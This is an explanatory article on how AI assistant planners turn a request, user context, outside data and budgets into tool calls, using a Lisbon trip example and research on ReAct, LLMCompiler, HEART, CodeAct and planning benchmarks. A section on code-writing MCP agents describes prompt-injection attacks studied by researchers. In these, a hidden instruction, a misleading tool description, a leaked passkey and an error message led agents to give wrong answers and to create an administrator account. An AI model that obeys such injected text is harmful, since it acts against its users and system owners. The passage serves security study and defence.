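# How AI assistants plan tasks: turning a request, user context, outside data and limited resources into tool calls

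## What is an agent planner, and what does it work with?

An agent planner is the part of an AI assistant that decides which steps to take, and in what order, to carry out a request. In current assistants it is usually a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A chatbot that only answers questions hardly needs a planner, but an assistant that books flights, edits calendars and sends email needs one because its steps depend on one another and some are hard to reverse.

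A user might ask an assistant, "Get me to Thursday's client meeting in Lisbon for under €600, and move anything that clashes." The assistant then has to find the meeting, find out where the user is travelling from, search for flights, compare their prices with the limit, buy a ticket, and reschedule anything that conflicts with the trip. Each step needs software other than the language model, and the user hasn't said which software to use.

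### Models, tools and the loop that joins them

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and produces its output one token at a time. Companies commonly charge developers by the token, and a model's context window limits how many tokens it can take in at once. On its own, a model can only write text, so it cannot look up a fare or change a calendar.

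Tools supply those means. A tool is a program that the model can call by name, and behind it there is often an API (application programming interface), the interface through which one program uses another. Airlines' booking services have APIs, and so do most online calendars. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, describe how a model invokes a tool: it generates output in a specific format, typically a snippet of JSON, a plain-text notation for labelled data. For the Lisbon request the first such tool call might look like this:

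```
{"tool": "find_events",
 "arguments": {"date": "2026-12-10", "text": "Lisbon"}}
```

Sander and colleagues note that a model can often use a new tool without retraining if its prompt, the text it receives, includes a description of the tool. This makes tools easy to add, but the planner may have no information about a tool beyond a few lines that somebody else wrote.

The harness is the software around the model that assembles its context, runs its tool calls and returns the results. When the Lisbon request arrives, the harness sends the model a text containing the request, descriptions of the available tools and some of the information the assistant already has about the user. The model writes the call shown above. The harness recognises the format, checks that the user has allowed access to the calendar, and sends the query to the calendar's API. The API returns, say, a meeting at 15:00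 with a street address. The harness adds this to the text and runs the model again. The model now has a time and a place in its context, so it can write a flight search as its next call. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of a call, or until the harness stops it.

Sander and colleagues divide the same cycle into receiving a task, thinking, acting and observing. The agent can revise its plan after each observation. Each turn adds text, so a long task uses more tokens and may fill the context window.

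Without a common standard, developers would have to write separate code to connect each assistant to each service. A protocol, a set of agreed rules for the format, order and meaning of messages, removes much of that work. Services can use one such protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), to describe their tools to AI models and receive calls. Sander and colleagues classified nine open-source protocols, some for reaching tools and data and others for communication between agents. They found no universally accepted standard and expect several layered protocols to coexist in the long run.

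### The classical planning problem

Computer scientists worked on planning long before language models existed. STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, dates from around 1970 and gave the field its basic way of describing actions. In 1998 Drew McDermott and colleagues built on it to create the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), so that planning programs could compete on the same problems.

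In its simplest form the problem has three parts, all written in terms of facts that are either true or false. There is an initial state s₀, the set of facts true at the start. There is a goal G, a set of facts that must be true at the end. And there is a set A of actions, where each action a carries three lists:

- pre(a), its preconditions, the facts that must hold before the action can happen
- add(a), the facts it makes true
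- del(a), the facts it makes false

An action a is possible in a state s when s contains everything in pre(a). Carrying it out removes the facts in del(a) and then adds those in add(a), giving the new state s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a). A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is possible when its turn comes and the final state contains all of G.

A simplified trip to Lisbon shows how this works. At the start, the traveller is at the home airport, a seat is free and the payment card works. The action "book" requires the free seat and the working card; it adds a ticket and deletes the free seat. The action "fly" requires a ticket and that the traveller is at the home airport; it deletes both of these facts and adds that the traveller is in Lisbon. If the goal is to be in Lisbon, "fly" cannot come first, because there is no ticket until "book" adds one. The preconditions determine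 the order of the plan, so no programmer has to specify it.

PDDL separates the description of the actions from the description of a particular start and goal, so one general-purpose program can plan for delivery lorries or for a robot with two grippers. A problem with n true-or-false facts has up to 2ⁿ states, which is more than a trillion for forty facts. Planning programs therefore search selectively, using rules of thumb to estimate which states are closer to the goal. If the description is accurate, the plan they find will reach the goal.

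That guarantee depends on the classical problem's strong assumptions. There is one agent and one known initial state, and actions take no time, happen one after another and always have their listed effects. An assistant working on the Lisbon request cannot count on any of these assumptions, and four differences matter most.

The goal is unclear. "Anything that clashes" could mean events during the meeting, events during the whole journey, or only those the user would mind missing. The user also did not ask for a return flight, though most people would want one.

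The state is only partly visible to the planner. For example, seat availability is stored on an airline's servers, and a colleague's free hours are in the colleague's calendar. Other people can also change the state, so a seat that was free during the search may be gone by the time of purchase.

The actions are described in prose. A booking tool may be described as booking a flight for a passenger, with a list of its input fields but no mention that it charges the card immediately or that the fare is non-refundable. In classical terms, part of pre(a), add(a) or del(a) is missing. A classical planner cannot start from such a description, but a language model can, provided it infers the missing parts.

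Finally, every call an assistant makes takes time and tokens, and a few also spend the user's money. In the simplest classical problem, by contrast, a plan of fifty steps is as valid as a plan of five.

Planning researchers have developed formal ways to represent costs and hidden information. In 2002, PDDL gained measures of plan quality and numerical quantities, which can represent prices and durations. A probabilistic version followed in 2004, and PDDL gained preferences among outcomes in 2006. A related language used in the 2011 competition covered states that the planner can observe only in part. With all of these languages, somebody still has to write the goal and the actions in formal notation, which people don't do before asking an assistant for a trip to Lisbon.

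Language models fill this gap because they can work directly from loose wording, though some systems still pass the formal part of the problem to a classical solver. But language models don't offer a classical solver's guarantees. Sander and colleagues note that language model agents may produce infeasible or inefficient plans, and that small changes to a prompt can lead to entirely different outputs.

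### Five inputs and one choice

The assistant must choose a workflow, which is an executable plan that specifies the tool calls, their arguments, and their order or dependencies. Five inputs affect that choice.

| Symbol | Input | What it contributes to the Lisbon request |
|---|---|---|
| r | Request: the user's words | The destination, the day, the €600 limit, and permission to move clashing events |
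| u | User context: what the assistant can learn from past conversations, stored memory and connected apps | The meeting's time and address, the home airport, usual travel habits, the events already in the calendar |
| T | Tool catalogue: the tools available, with their descriptions | Flight search, booking and payment, reading and editing the calendar, email |
| d | Outside data: what other services return | Current fares and seats, timetables, other people's availability |
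| b | Budget: limits on money, time, tokens and number of calls | The €600, the hours left before the flight must leave, the computing allowance on the user's account |

Stating the problem takes a little more notation. Let w stand for a workflow and W(T) for all the workflows that the tools in T make possible. Let g stand for one complete reading of what the user wants, covering both the result and the constraints, which are the conditions the plan must respect. The user has one reading in mind, but the planner sees only r and u, so several values of g remain possible. A good planner then picks the w in W(T) with the highest score, where

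score(w) = Σ P(g | r, u) × P(w achieves g within b | u, d)

and the sum runs over every possible reading g. The first factor is the probability that g is what the user meant, given the request and the user context. The second is the probability that the workflow delivers it without breaking a constraint or exceeding the budget, given what the planner knows about the user and the outside world.

For example, suppose the €600 limit might cover flights and hotel together, or flights alone. Workflow A books both for €580 and gives the traveller a 90% chance of reaching the meeting on time. Workflow B uses an earlier flight, which raises that chance to 98%, but costs €560 for flights and €140 for the hotel. Workflow A is within the limit on either reading, so it scores 0.90. Workflow B is within it only if the limit covers flights alone, so its score is 0.98 multiplied by the probability of that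 reading. Workflow B is therefore the better choice only if that probability is above about 92%.

A language model writes the next call without working through this sum term by term. Any weighing happens inside the model, where neither the user nor the developer can easily inspect it. The formula is a standard for judging the choice, and it helps distinguish failures that look the same to the traveller who misses the meeting. The planner may have settled on the wrong Thursday (an error in g), had no tool for booking trains when the flights were full (a gap in T), or relied on a fare that had already sold out (outdated d).

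d is incomplete at the start. The assistant learns the fares only by calling the search tool, and each call uses up part of b, so its plan has to include these searches and leave enough of b for them.

### Assistants on the market in late 2026

Several companies now sell assistants that handle this kind of problem across a user's apps. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026. It breaks a complex project into smaller steps and can work on it for hours, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). Plugins connect it to email, calendars, Slack, Google Drive and other systems, which supply much of u and T. The user decides what it may access and when it needs approval. A connection added in October, which is directly relevant to the Lisbon request, lets ChatGPT read, schedule and update events in Apple's iCloud Calendar, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI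 Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026).

ChatGPT's customers see the computing part of b as an allowance. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), more complex tasks may use more of it, and the company doubled the allowance on two of its Pro plans on 29 October.

Anthropic's counterpart is Claude Cowork, which uses the same architecture as Claude Code, the company's programming agent, according to Anthropic's *Overview* of the product. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* explains that the assistant first tries direct connections to other services, which are faster and more precise, then a web browser, and operates the user's screen only as a last resort. Deleting anything requires the user's approval, and a permission setting makes Claude show its plan and wait before any significant step. Microsoft has a similar product, Copilot Cowork, which Geo News' *OpenAI unveils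 AI agent to complete work tasks across apps* (2026) lists among ChatGPT Work's rivals.

Google announced a personal agent called Gemini Spark in May 2026. Spark ran on the Gemini 3.5 model and used a harness called Antigravity (Google, 2026, *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help*). In the same announcement, Google introduced MCP connections to the restaurant-booking service OpenTable and the grocery service Instacart. In October, it moved Spark to a "Task" button on the Gemini app's home screen (Kerns, 2026, *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier*). Google has a separate agent for workplaces, which Kurian (2026, *Gemini at Work 2026*) presented as working directly inside Gmail, Calendar and Google's other office apps. When it launched in October, it was available only to business customers in a private preview (Sood, 2026, *Google just gave Gemini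 a new role to fill at work*).

Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that the consumer version became free in six countries on 17 November. One of his examples has much the same structure as the Lisbon request. He asked for an early Friday service appointment for the family car at one of the two nearest dealerships. Gemini found both on a map, telephoned them at the same time, booked a slot and put it in his calendar in under five minutes (Newsroom America, *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries*, 2026). Users can set a firm spending cap in advance, and Google designed the assistant to pause for confirmation before it presses "Buy".

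These accounts come from the sellers and describe chosen examples and intended behaviour. Neither OpenAI's launch post nor Anthropic's product page gives a task success rate, and Woodward concedes that testing has not eliminated all of Gemini's mistakes. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, reports that Gemini also sometimes hands the final click back to the user. Location also limits the tools. Telephone calls to businesses work only in the United States, excluding five states. A traveller with a budget in euros may not have the service at all. Google's undated help page, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, currently excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and none of the six countries in the November launch is in Europe.

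## What forms can a plan take, and how does it become tool calls?

A planner can write out a whole workflow before anything runs, or choose each tool call only after seeing the result of the last one. Researchers have also written plans as graphs, hierarchies and short computer programs. The plan's form determines which calls can run at the same time, how often the language model has to run, and how the assistant handles changes partway through, such as a flight selling out.

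### The interleaved loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known form of step-wise planning. Its agent alternates between thoughts and actions, where the actions are tool calls. A thought is text the model writes for its own later use. It changes nothing in the outside world, but it stays in the context and can affect the next step.

For the Lisbon request, after the calendar returns the 15:00 meeting, the model might write a thought that the traveller must land by early afternoon, then search for flights that meet that limit. Nothing is fixed beyond the next call, except any intentions the model has written in its thoughts.

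Yao and colleagues tried this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. The agent could search for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. It answered 27.4% of the questions correctly, against 25.7% for a version that acted without writing thoughts. In a sample of its wrong answers, 47% came from reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated earlier thoughts and actions. Because the model may never choose to finish, a harness also needs a cap on the number of steps. On these questions, allowing more than seven steps brought no improvement.

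ReAct's advantage looked much larger in ALFWorld, a text-based game. But *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance there to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resemble the task, rather than to mixing thoughts with actions. The loop still lets an agent use information it did not have at the start, but there is weaker evidence that writing out thoughts helps it choose better actions.

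### The fixed list

In a plan-and-execute design, the model writes all the steps before the harness carries out any of them. An early example is *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), which combines ChatGPT with the specialised AI models on the website Hugging Face. ChatGPT turns the request into a list of tasks and picks a model for each one. The harness runs those models, and ChatGPT writes a reply from their results.

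Each task in the list has a name, a number, its arguments, and a field called "dep" that lists the numbers of the tasks it depends on. Suppose a user wants a picture of a girl reading a book, in the same pose as a person in a photograph. Task 0 detects the pose. Task 1 draws the picture, so it has 0 in its "dep" field and a placeholder where the pose should go. When task 0 finishes, the harness replaces the placeholder with the detected pose. Tasks that don't depend on each other can run at the same time.

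A list of steps written in advance can't react to what happens as it runs. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023) point out in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* that HuggingGPT can't replan. If the Lisbon flight search returned nothing under €600, such a system couldn't try the evening before or a nearby airport.

### The dependency graph

Kim and colleagues' LLMCompiler represents the plan as a graph. Each task is a point, with an arrow to every task that needs its output. The arrows never form a loop, so there is always a task that can start.

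In one example, a user asks how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to exceed Apple's. The planner writes two searches, numbered $1 and $2, and a calculation whose arguments contain "$1" and "$2" as placeholders. A small conventional program, the task fetching unit, sends both searches at the same time. When the results arrive, it replaces the placeholders with them and sends the calculation to be run. After the last task, the model either answers or sends the intermediate results back to the planner for a new graph of tasks. The planner can also pass on each task as soon as it has written it, so the first searches begin before the plan is complete.

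Leaving the clashing events aside, suppose the Lisbon request needs five steps with the following durations.

| Step | Waits for | Duration | Starts at | Ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read calendar | nothing | 1 s | 0 s | 1 s |
| Search flights | calendar | 4 s | 1 s | 5 s |
| Search hotels | calendar | 3 s | 1 s | 4 s |
| Check total price | both searches | 1 s | 5 s | 6 s |
| Book | price check | 2 s | 6 s | 8 s |

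The steps take 1 + 4 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 11 seconds if they run one after another, and 1 + max(4, 3) + 1 + 2 = 8 seconds if the two searches run in parallel. A step ends at its own duration plus the latest end time among the steps it waits for, so the total is set by the chain of dependent steps that takes the most time. Here, cutting the flight search from four seconds to three would save one second, but a faster hotel search would not reduce the total.

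Booking has to wait for the price check, even though the flight and hotel details it needs come from the searches, which are both complete after five seconds. A harness that starts every call as soon as its arguments are ready could therefore buy the ticket while the price check is still running. If the flight costs €450 and the hotel €180, the traveller would then have a ticket for a trip that exceeds the €600 limit, assuming the limit covers both, and might lose the whole fare. An unnecessary search would waste only a few seconds. The planner can prevent early booking by making the booking tool take its items from the output of the price check.

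Actual savings are smaller than the number of parallel calls suggests, because planning takes time too. Kim and colleagues express this with two formulas for N independent tasks, where Pᵢ is the time the model spends planning task i and Eᵢ the time the tool takes to run it:

- one at a time: T = Σ (Pᵢ + Eᵢ)
- in parallel: T = Σ Pᵢ + max Eᵢ

Running N tasks in parallel would be N times faster than running them one after another if planning took no time and all the tasks were equally long. In a film-recommendation test with eight independent searches, LLMCompiler was 3.7 times faster than a version of ReAct with extra instructions against looping and stopping early. Planning and writing the final answer took 3.5 of LLMCompiler's 5.5 seconds, and the slowest search took nearly twice as long as the average one. These times will have changed as models have become faster since 2023, but a plan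 still can't finish before its slowest branch does.

LLMCompiler's planner rarely got the task graph wrong. On questions that needed a search tool and a maths tool, Kim and colleagues traced only three of its 36 failures to planning errors, such as a task taking its input from the wrong earlier task. Most of the others happened while a tool was running. A trip that involves flights, hotels and other people's calendars has more connections between tasks for a planner to get wrong.

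### Subgoals for workers

A planner that writes a detailed graph for a long task must foresee every call. A hierarchy avoids this because the upper planner only sets subgoals, such as "arrange the flight" or "free Thursday afternoon", and workers choose the individual calls. The workers are usually language models with their own tools. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two variants. In HIPLAN, an upper level sets milestones and a lower level works out how to reach them. ADaPT starts with a simple plan and breaks a step into smaller ones only when that step fails.

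The upper level can be a classical planner instead of a language model. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, by Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, demonstrates this with travel booking. The planner reads PDDL, the formal planning language from the 1990s, and produces a plan to book a flight and then a hotel. A booking agent built on a language model looks up the available options and picks one that fits the budget. A monitor then checks each booking. If a call failed, the system tries again. If the booking went through but conflicts with the rest of the plan, for example because the flight lands too late, another agent updates the PDDL description and the planner produces a new plan.

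Workers' choices affect one another. The cheapest flight may land after the hotel's reception has closed, and a worker told only to "book a flight" has no reason to avoid that flight. Daneshi and colleagues therefore tell each worker how its step connects to later ones. They also warn that the upper planner relies on workers' reports about the world, which may be wrong. If a worker mistakenly reports a booking as complete, the planner won't replan when it should.

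### A search over several plans

In a survey of reasoning in AI agents, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) contrast ReAct, which chooses one continuation at each step, with Tree-of-Thoughts, which keeps several partial solutions open. Tree-of-Thoughts estimates a value v(u) for each partial solution u and searches for the path with the highest total value.

Kim and colleagues explain the method with the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers to make 24. From 2, 4, 4 and 7, the model may propose 7 − 4 = 3, which leaves 2, 3 and 4. This proposal leads to a solution, since 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. In a second call, the model judges how promising each proposal is, and only the best ones continue. For the Lisbon trip, the proposals might be an early flight on Thursday, a flight on Wednesday with a hotel, and a flight to Porto followed by a train.

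Comparing more candidates takes longer. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a search method called LATS explored as many as 30 sequences of actions before buying. Kim and colleagues found that it took about 18 minutes per task, while LLMCompiler, which inspected the listed products in parallel, took 11 seconds.

Outside a simulation, a planner also can't buy three tickets to find out which purchase works best. It can compare timetables and fares freely, but it must stop exploring before the first irreversible call. Xu and colleagues describe ARTIS, a system that tries high-risk actions in an internal simulator before committing to one. The result is only as good as the simulator's prediction of what the airline will do.

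### From a step to a tool call

Whatever form a plan takes, it must become something the harness can run. Xu and colleagues define the choice at each step as either a pair (d, u), where d is a tool and u is a valid set of arguments for it, or Finish(y), which ends the task with answer y. Running (d, u) returns feedback and may change the state of the world.

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives*, published the prompts with which their system, HEART, gets from a request to such pairs. The planner's prompt gives the model its instructions in this order:

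1. Analyse the intent: identify the task, the kinds of tools it needs, and any constraints or preferences the user has stated.
2. Check the information: output SUFFICIENT if the context holds everything that a complete plan needs. Otherwise output INSUFFICIENT and ask the user only for what is missing.
3. Write the plan as an ordered list of steps in JSON.
4. After a failure report from the verifier, revise the plan to fix the problem and mark it "replanned": true.

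The planner chooses the tools but leaves the argument values to a second component, the router. Its prompt allows values from the request, from the user's answers to questions, or from the output of an earlier step, and forbids it to invent any. The router also sets a time limit and a number of retries for each call. With tools and values together, a plan for the Lisbon request might look like this:

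```
[{"step": 1, "tool": "find_events",
  "args": {"date": "2026-12-10", "text": "Lisbon"}},
 {"step": 2, "tool": "search_flights",
  "args": {"to": "LIS", "arrive_before": "$step_1.start"}},
 {"step": 3, "tool": "search_hotels",
  "args": {"near": "$step_1.address"}},
 {"step": 4, "tool": "check_total",
  "args": {"items": ["$step_2.best", "$step_3.best"], "max_eur": 600}},
 {"step": 5, "tool": "book",
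  "args": {"items": "$step_4.approved"}}]
```

Each argument in a tool call must have the right type. "max_eur" takes a number, so "€600" is invalid, and "date" takes a calendar date, so the user's "Thursday" has to be converted. In HEART, the router writes its request in ordinary language, and a model wrapped around each tool converts the values into the required types, checks that none are missing, and makes the call. If it can't do this, it must report the failure rather than silently retry.

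The verifier then checks whether the call achieved the step's purpose, whether the arguments matched the user's intent, whether the tool ran without errors, and whether the outcome respects the constraints. If any check fails, the verifier sends a report back to the planner. HEART stops when every step has passed. If it uses up three re-plans first, it stops and returns a failure report.

HEART's pass rate was much higher when it could revise its plan. Jin and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on ToolBench, a test built around more than 16,000 real APIs. The pass rate was 47.6% with no re-planning and 75.1% with up to three re-plans. Allowing five raised it only to 75.3%.

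HEART's verifier checks each result after the call has run, so on the Lisbon trip it would detect a €640 booking only after the money was spent. The plan therefore needs a separate price check before the booking. After a re-plan, HEART starts from the first step of the new list. If the flight booking succeeded but the hotel booking failed, the new plan must leave out the flight, or the traveller will get two tickets.

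### Programs that call tools

A plan can also be a program. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, proposed CodeAct, in which the model writes Python code and the tools are functions that the code can call. Variables carry one tool's output to the next, an "if" handles alternatives, and a loop repeats a call for each item in a list. For the Lisbon request, the code might be:

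```
meeting = find_events(date="2026-12-10", text="Lisbon")[0]
flights = search_flights(to="LIS", arrive_before=meeting.start)
hotels  = search_hotels(near=meeting.address)
options = [(f, h) for f in flights for h in hotels
           if f.price + h.price <= 600]
if options:
    book(min(options, key=total_price))
else:
    report("No flight and hotel together within 600 euros")
```

With 20 flights and 30 hotels, the program compares 600 combinations without the model having to read any of them. This is also a risk, because the program books the cheapest pair without the model checking it, even if it includes a flight at five in the morning. The program also runs its two searches one after the other, because ordinary Python executes lines in sequence unless the programmer arranges otherwise.

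Wang and colleagues compared tool calls written as code, JSON and plain text on 17 models. For single calls, code did about as well as the other formats or better with most models. On 82 tasks that typically required several tools, code had the highest success rate, or tied for it, with 12 of the 17. The strongest model, a GPT-4 version from November 2023, solved 74.4% of these tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It also needed about two fewer turns on average when using code. None of the open models solved more than 16% in any format, so code mainly helped models that could already solve many of the tasks.

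Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, applies the same idea to MCP, the common standard through which services describe their tools. It proposes that the agent write code that calls the MCP tools. In an ordinary MCP agent, the definitions of all connected tools and every intermediate result go into the model's context. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that these sometimes take up more than 50,000 tokens before the agent has read the request.

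### Ordinary MCP agents against agents that write code

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs. The ordinary agent called one tool, read the result and chose the next. The code-writing agent looked for relevant tools after receiving the request, wrote a single program for the whole task, ran it in a sandbox (an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the computer), and read only the final result. If the program failed, the agent used the error message to write a new one.

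Both agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which are well behind the models of late 2026. The tasks came from MCP-Bench, a benchmark for agents that use real MCP servers, the programs through which services offer their tools. Felendler and colleagues chose ten servers, on subjects such as weather, Wikipedia, mathematics and used-car prices. They used 20 tasks that needed one server, ten that needed two and four that needed three. Three judges based on GPT-4o scored the results.

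The ordinary agent often took dozens of turns, while the code-writing agent finished most tasks in one. Part of this gap comes from how turns are counted, since running a program counts as one turn however many tools it calls. But the code-writing agent also used substantially fewer tokens, especially on tasks with two or three servers, and was faster on average, and these savings don't depend on how turns are counted. It did have more unusually slow runs, mostly because it spent a long time looking for tools.

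In *Code execution with MCP*, a smaller test by the analyst firm AIMultiple, input fell from 771,000 tokens to 165,000. But output, which developers usually pay more for, rose 2.2-fold because the model had to write the code.

The two agents did about equally well on most of the tasks that Felendler and colleagues ran. The code-writing agent did worse on some of the three-server tasks, typically because its program lacked a branch for a situation that arose. The ordinary agent could recover by trying something else. It also sometimes did better on open-ended work with text from Wikipedia or Reddit, where each result affects what to look for next. Code suited calculations and tasks in which one result leads to many independent calls. These results suggest that a program would suit the Lisbon price comparison but not working out which colleague would mind a moved meeting. However, there were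 only four three-server tasks, so the comparison provides little evidence of how often complex plans fail.

The savings come with new security risks. In an ordinary agent, malicious text from a tool can mislead the model. In a code-writing agent it can also end up shaping a program that runs. Felendler and colleagues list 16 types of attack and carried out four of them against a database that controlled access to doors:

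- An instruction hidden in a file that described the database made the agent reverse a query. Asked who could open door C, it returned the people who could not.
- A misleading tool description made the agent write one failing program after another without end.
- A tool returned another person's passkey, and the program used it to produce a wrong answer that looked correct.
- An error message told the agent to create an administrator account with full access, and the next program did so.

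They classify the first two as threats to both designs and the last two as specific to code. The passkey attack may not be specific to code, since an ordinary agent that copied the false value into its next call would get the same wrong answer. The error-message attack is closer to a new kind of problem, because the agent carried it out while repairing its own code in the normal way.

A sandbox did not prevent this because the program used only tools it had permission to use. Felendler and colleagues added checks on the code before it runs and a separate model that screens tool descriptions, results and error messages for hidden instructions. These defences blocked all four attacks in every trial, but no trial included an attacker who knew about the defences and tried to get around them.

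## Is it better to plan the whole task first or one step at a time?

Neither approach is better for every task. In tests published in 2026, giving an agent a written plan and then letting it work as usual made little difference. Agents often departed from the plan, and the most successful method varied with the task and the model.

Planning the whole task first helps when a requirement depends on several steps together. If the €600 for the Lisbon trip must cover both flight and hotel, an assistant that plans only its next step might buy a flight that leaves too little for any hotel. Planning the whole trip first lets it search for both before buying either. The user can also read a complete plan and object before the assistant does anything irreversible.

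Planning one step at a time lets the assistant base each decision on better information. It doesn't know which events clash until it opens the calendar, or whether any affordable flight lands in time until it searches. A plan written before then has to rely on guesses or include a branch for every outcome. If the calendar shows that the client has moved the meeting to Friday, a step-wise planner can change the plan, while a harness running a fixed plan would still book Thursday's flight.

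An assistant can combine the two approaches by writing a full plan and revising it as results arrive. It then matters how much the planner decides in advance and how strictly the harness makes the agent follow the plan.

### How errors add up, and how agents recover

Long tasks are hard for both kinds of planner. Suppose a planner gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then

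P(success) = pⁿ

With p = 0.98 and n = 50, this gives 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. A planner that gets each step right 98% of the time would fail almost two thirds of its 50-step tasks.

But an agent that sees the results of its actions can sometimes repair a mistake. Let r be the probability that it notices a wrong step and puts it right. A step now does lasting damage only if it is wrong and the repair fails, so

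P(success) = (p + (1 − p) × r)ⁿ

If r is 0.8, each step comes out right with probability 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.996, and the chance of completing all fifty rises to 0.82. The agent makes mistakes just as often as before, but it repairs most of them, which takes extra steps.

A fixed plan that the harness runs without revision has an r of zero. So does any step that can't be undone, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, however it was planned. This favours revising the plan along the way and taking particular care before a purchase. Steps also aren't independent. A planner that gets Thursday's date wrong will book the wrong flight and hotel and move the wrong events.

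METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software.

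If each minute of the skilled person's work counts as one step in the first formula, a 27-hour task has 1,620 steps, and a 50% success rate requires p to be about 0.9996, or one ruinous error in roughly 2,300 steps. An agent that couldn't repair its mistakes would need to be that accurate, but one that writes software doesn't, because it can run its code, read the error message and try again. The horizon doesn't show how much of an agent's success comes from making fewer mistakes and how much from fixing more of them. Still, once an agent can repair its mistakes, the error rate per step is a poor predictor of success on a long task.

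The horizons are imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR has few very long tasks and often has to estimate how long people would take to do them. Claude Opus 4.6, released early in 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimated doubling time also depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

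Recovery also depends on being able to tell that something has gone wrong. Some of METR's newer tasks call for judgement, and models remain weaker on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the Lisbon trip, a program can check that the total is under €600 but not whether a colleague will resent a moved meeting.

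### Whole plans and next steps in the Agent Planning Benchmark

A test that counts only finished tasks can't separate a bad plan from a good plan that ran into a faulty tool. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, therefore tested planning without running any tools. Their benchmark, published in June, has 4,209 cases in 22 subject areas, some with images or video:

- 1,109 cases ask for a complete plan, with an average length of about 12 steps.
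- 900 give the model the first part of a task, with the tools' results, and ask for the next one, two or three steps.
- 1,500 add irrelevant tools to the catalogue.
- 300 contain a tool that has just failed.
- 400 are impossible to carry out.

The tasks come from five existing datasets and from real use of an online agent platform. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote many of them to be longer and harder. A second model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged each answer against a reference solution, marking it correct or incorrect and recording which of six types of error it contained, if any. An answer can contain several types. The table shows how often each type appeared in GPT-5's answers, with examples from the Lisbon request.

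| Error | Example | Whole plans | Next steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: misunderstands the goal | Plans a holiday in Lisbon | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| E2: leaves out part of the task, or stops too early | Never moves the clashing events | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| E3: breaks a constraint | Plans a trip costing €640 | 16.4% | 5.9% |
| E4: faulty logic | Books a flight before finding out the meeting time | 6.3% | 16.3% |
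| E5: misuses a tool | Gives a street address where the tool needs an airport code | 2.3% | 8.2% |
| E6: invents something | Calls a tool that doesn't exist | 3.8% | 0.0% |

Broken constraints were the most common error when GPT-5 planned the whole task, and they were almost three times as common as when it planned only the next step. A twelve-step plan has more opportunities to break a constraint than a single step does, but considering all of it at once still doesn't ensure that a planner will meet the task's constraints.

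Sun and colleagues tested 12 models, six open and six proprietary. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers for all the proprietary models and one of the better open ones. The last two columns come from a smaller set of cases, before and after irrelevant tools were added.

| Model | Whole plans | Next steps | Whole plans, irrelevant tools added | Next steps, irrelevant tools added |
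|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 77.4 | 77.3 → 55.4 | 85.3 → 78.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | 80.1 | 77.2 → 69.9 | 80.0 → 82.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | 77.3 | 79.3 → 67.0 | 86.7 → 85.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0 | 69.2 | 61.3 → 54.7 | 80.0 → 78.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 66.6 | 53.3 → 40.2 | 78.0 → 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 19.5 | 57.6 | 26.7 → 21.4 | 73.3 → 69.6 |
| Qwen3VL-235B (open) | 21.8 | 60.2 | 30.7 → 29.7 | 74.0 → 75.5 |

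All 12 models scored lower on whole plans than on next steps, but this doesn't mean a step-wise agent would finish more tasks. A next-step case covers at most three steps and starts from a correct history, so the model never deals with its own earlier mistakes. The judge also had instructions to count any doubt about a next step as an error, and to mark a whole plan on whether it would solve the task. If 77.4% were GPT-5's chance of getting each of 12 steps right, the first formula would give it a 5% chance of a correct plan, but the judge accepted 74.5% of its plans.

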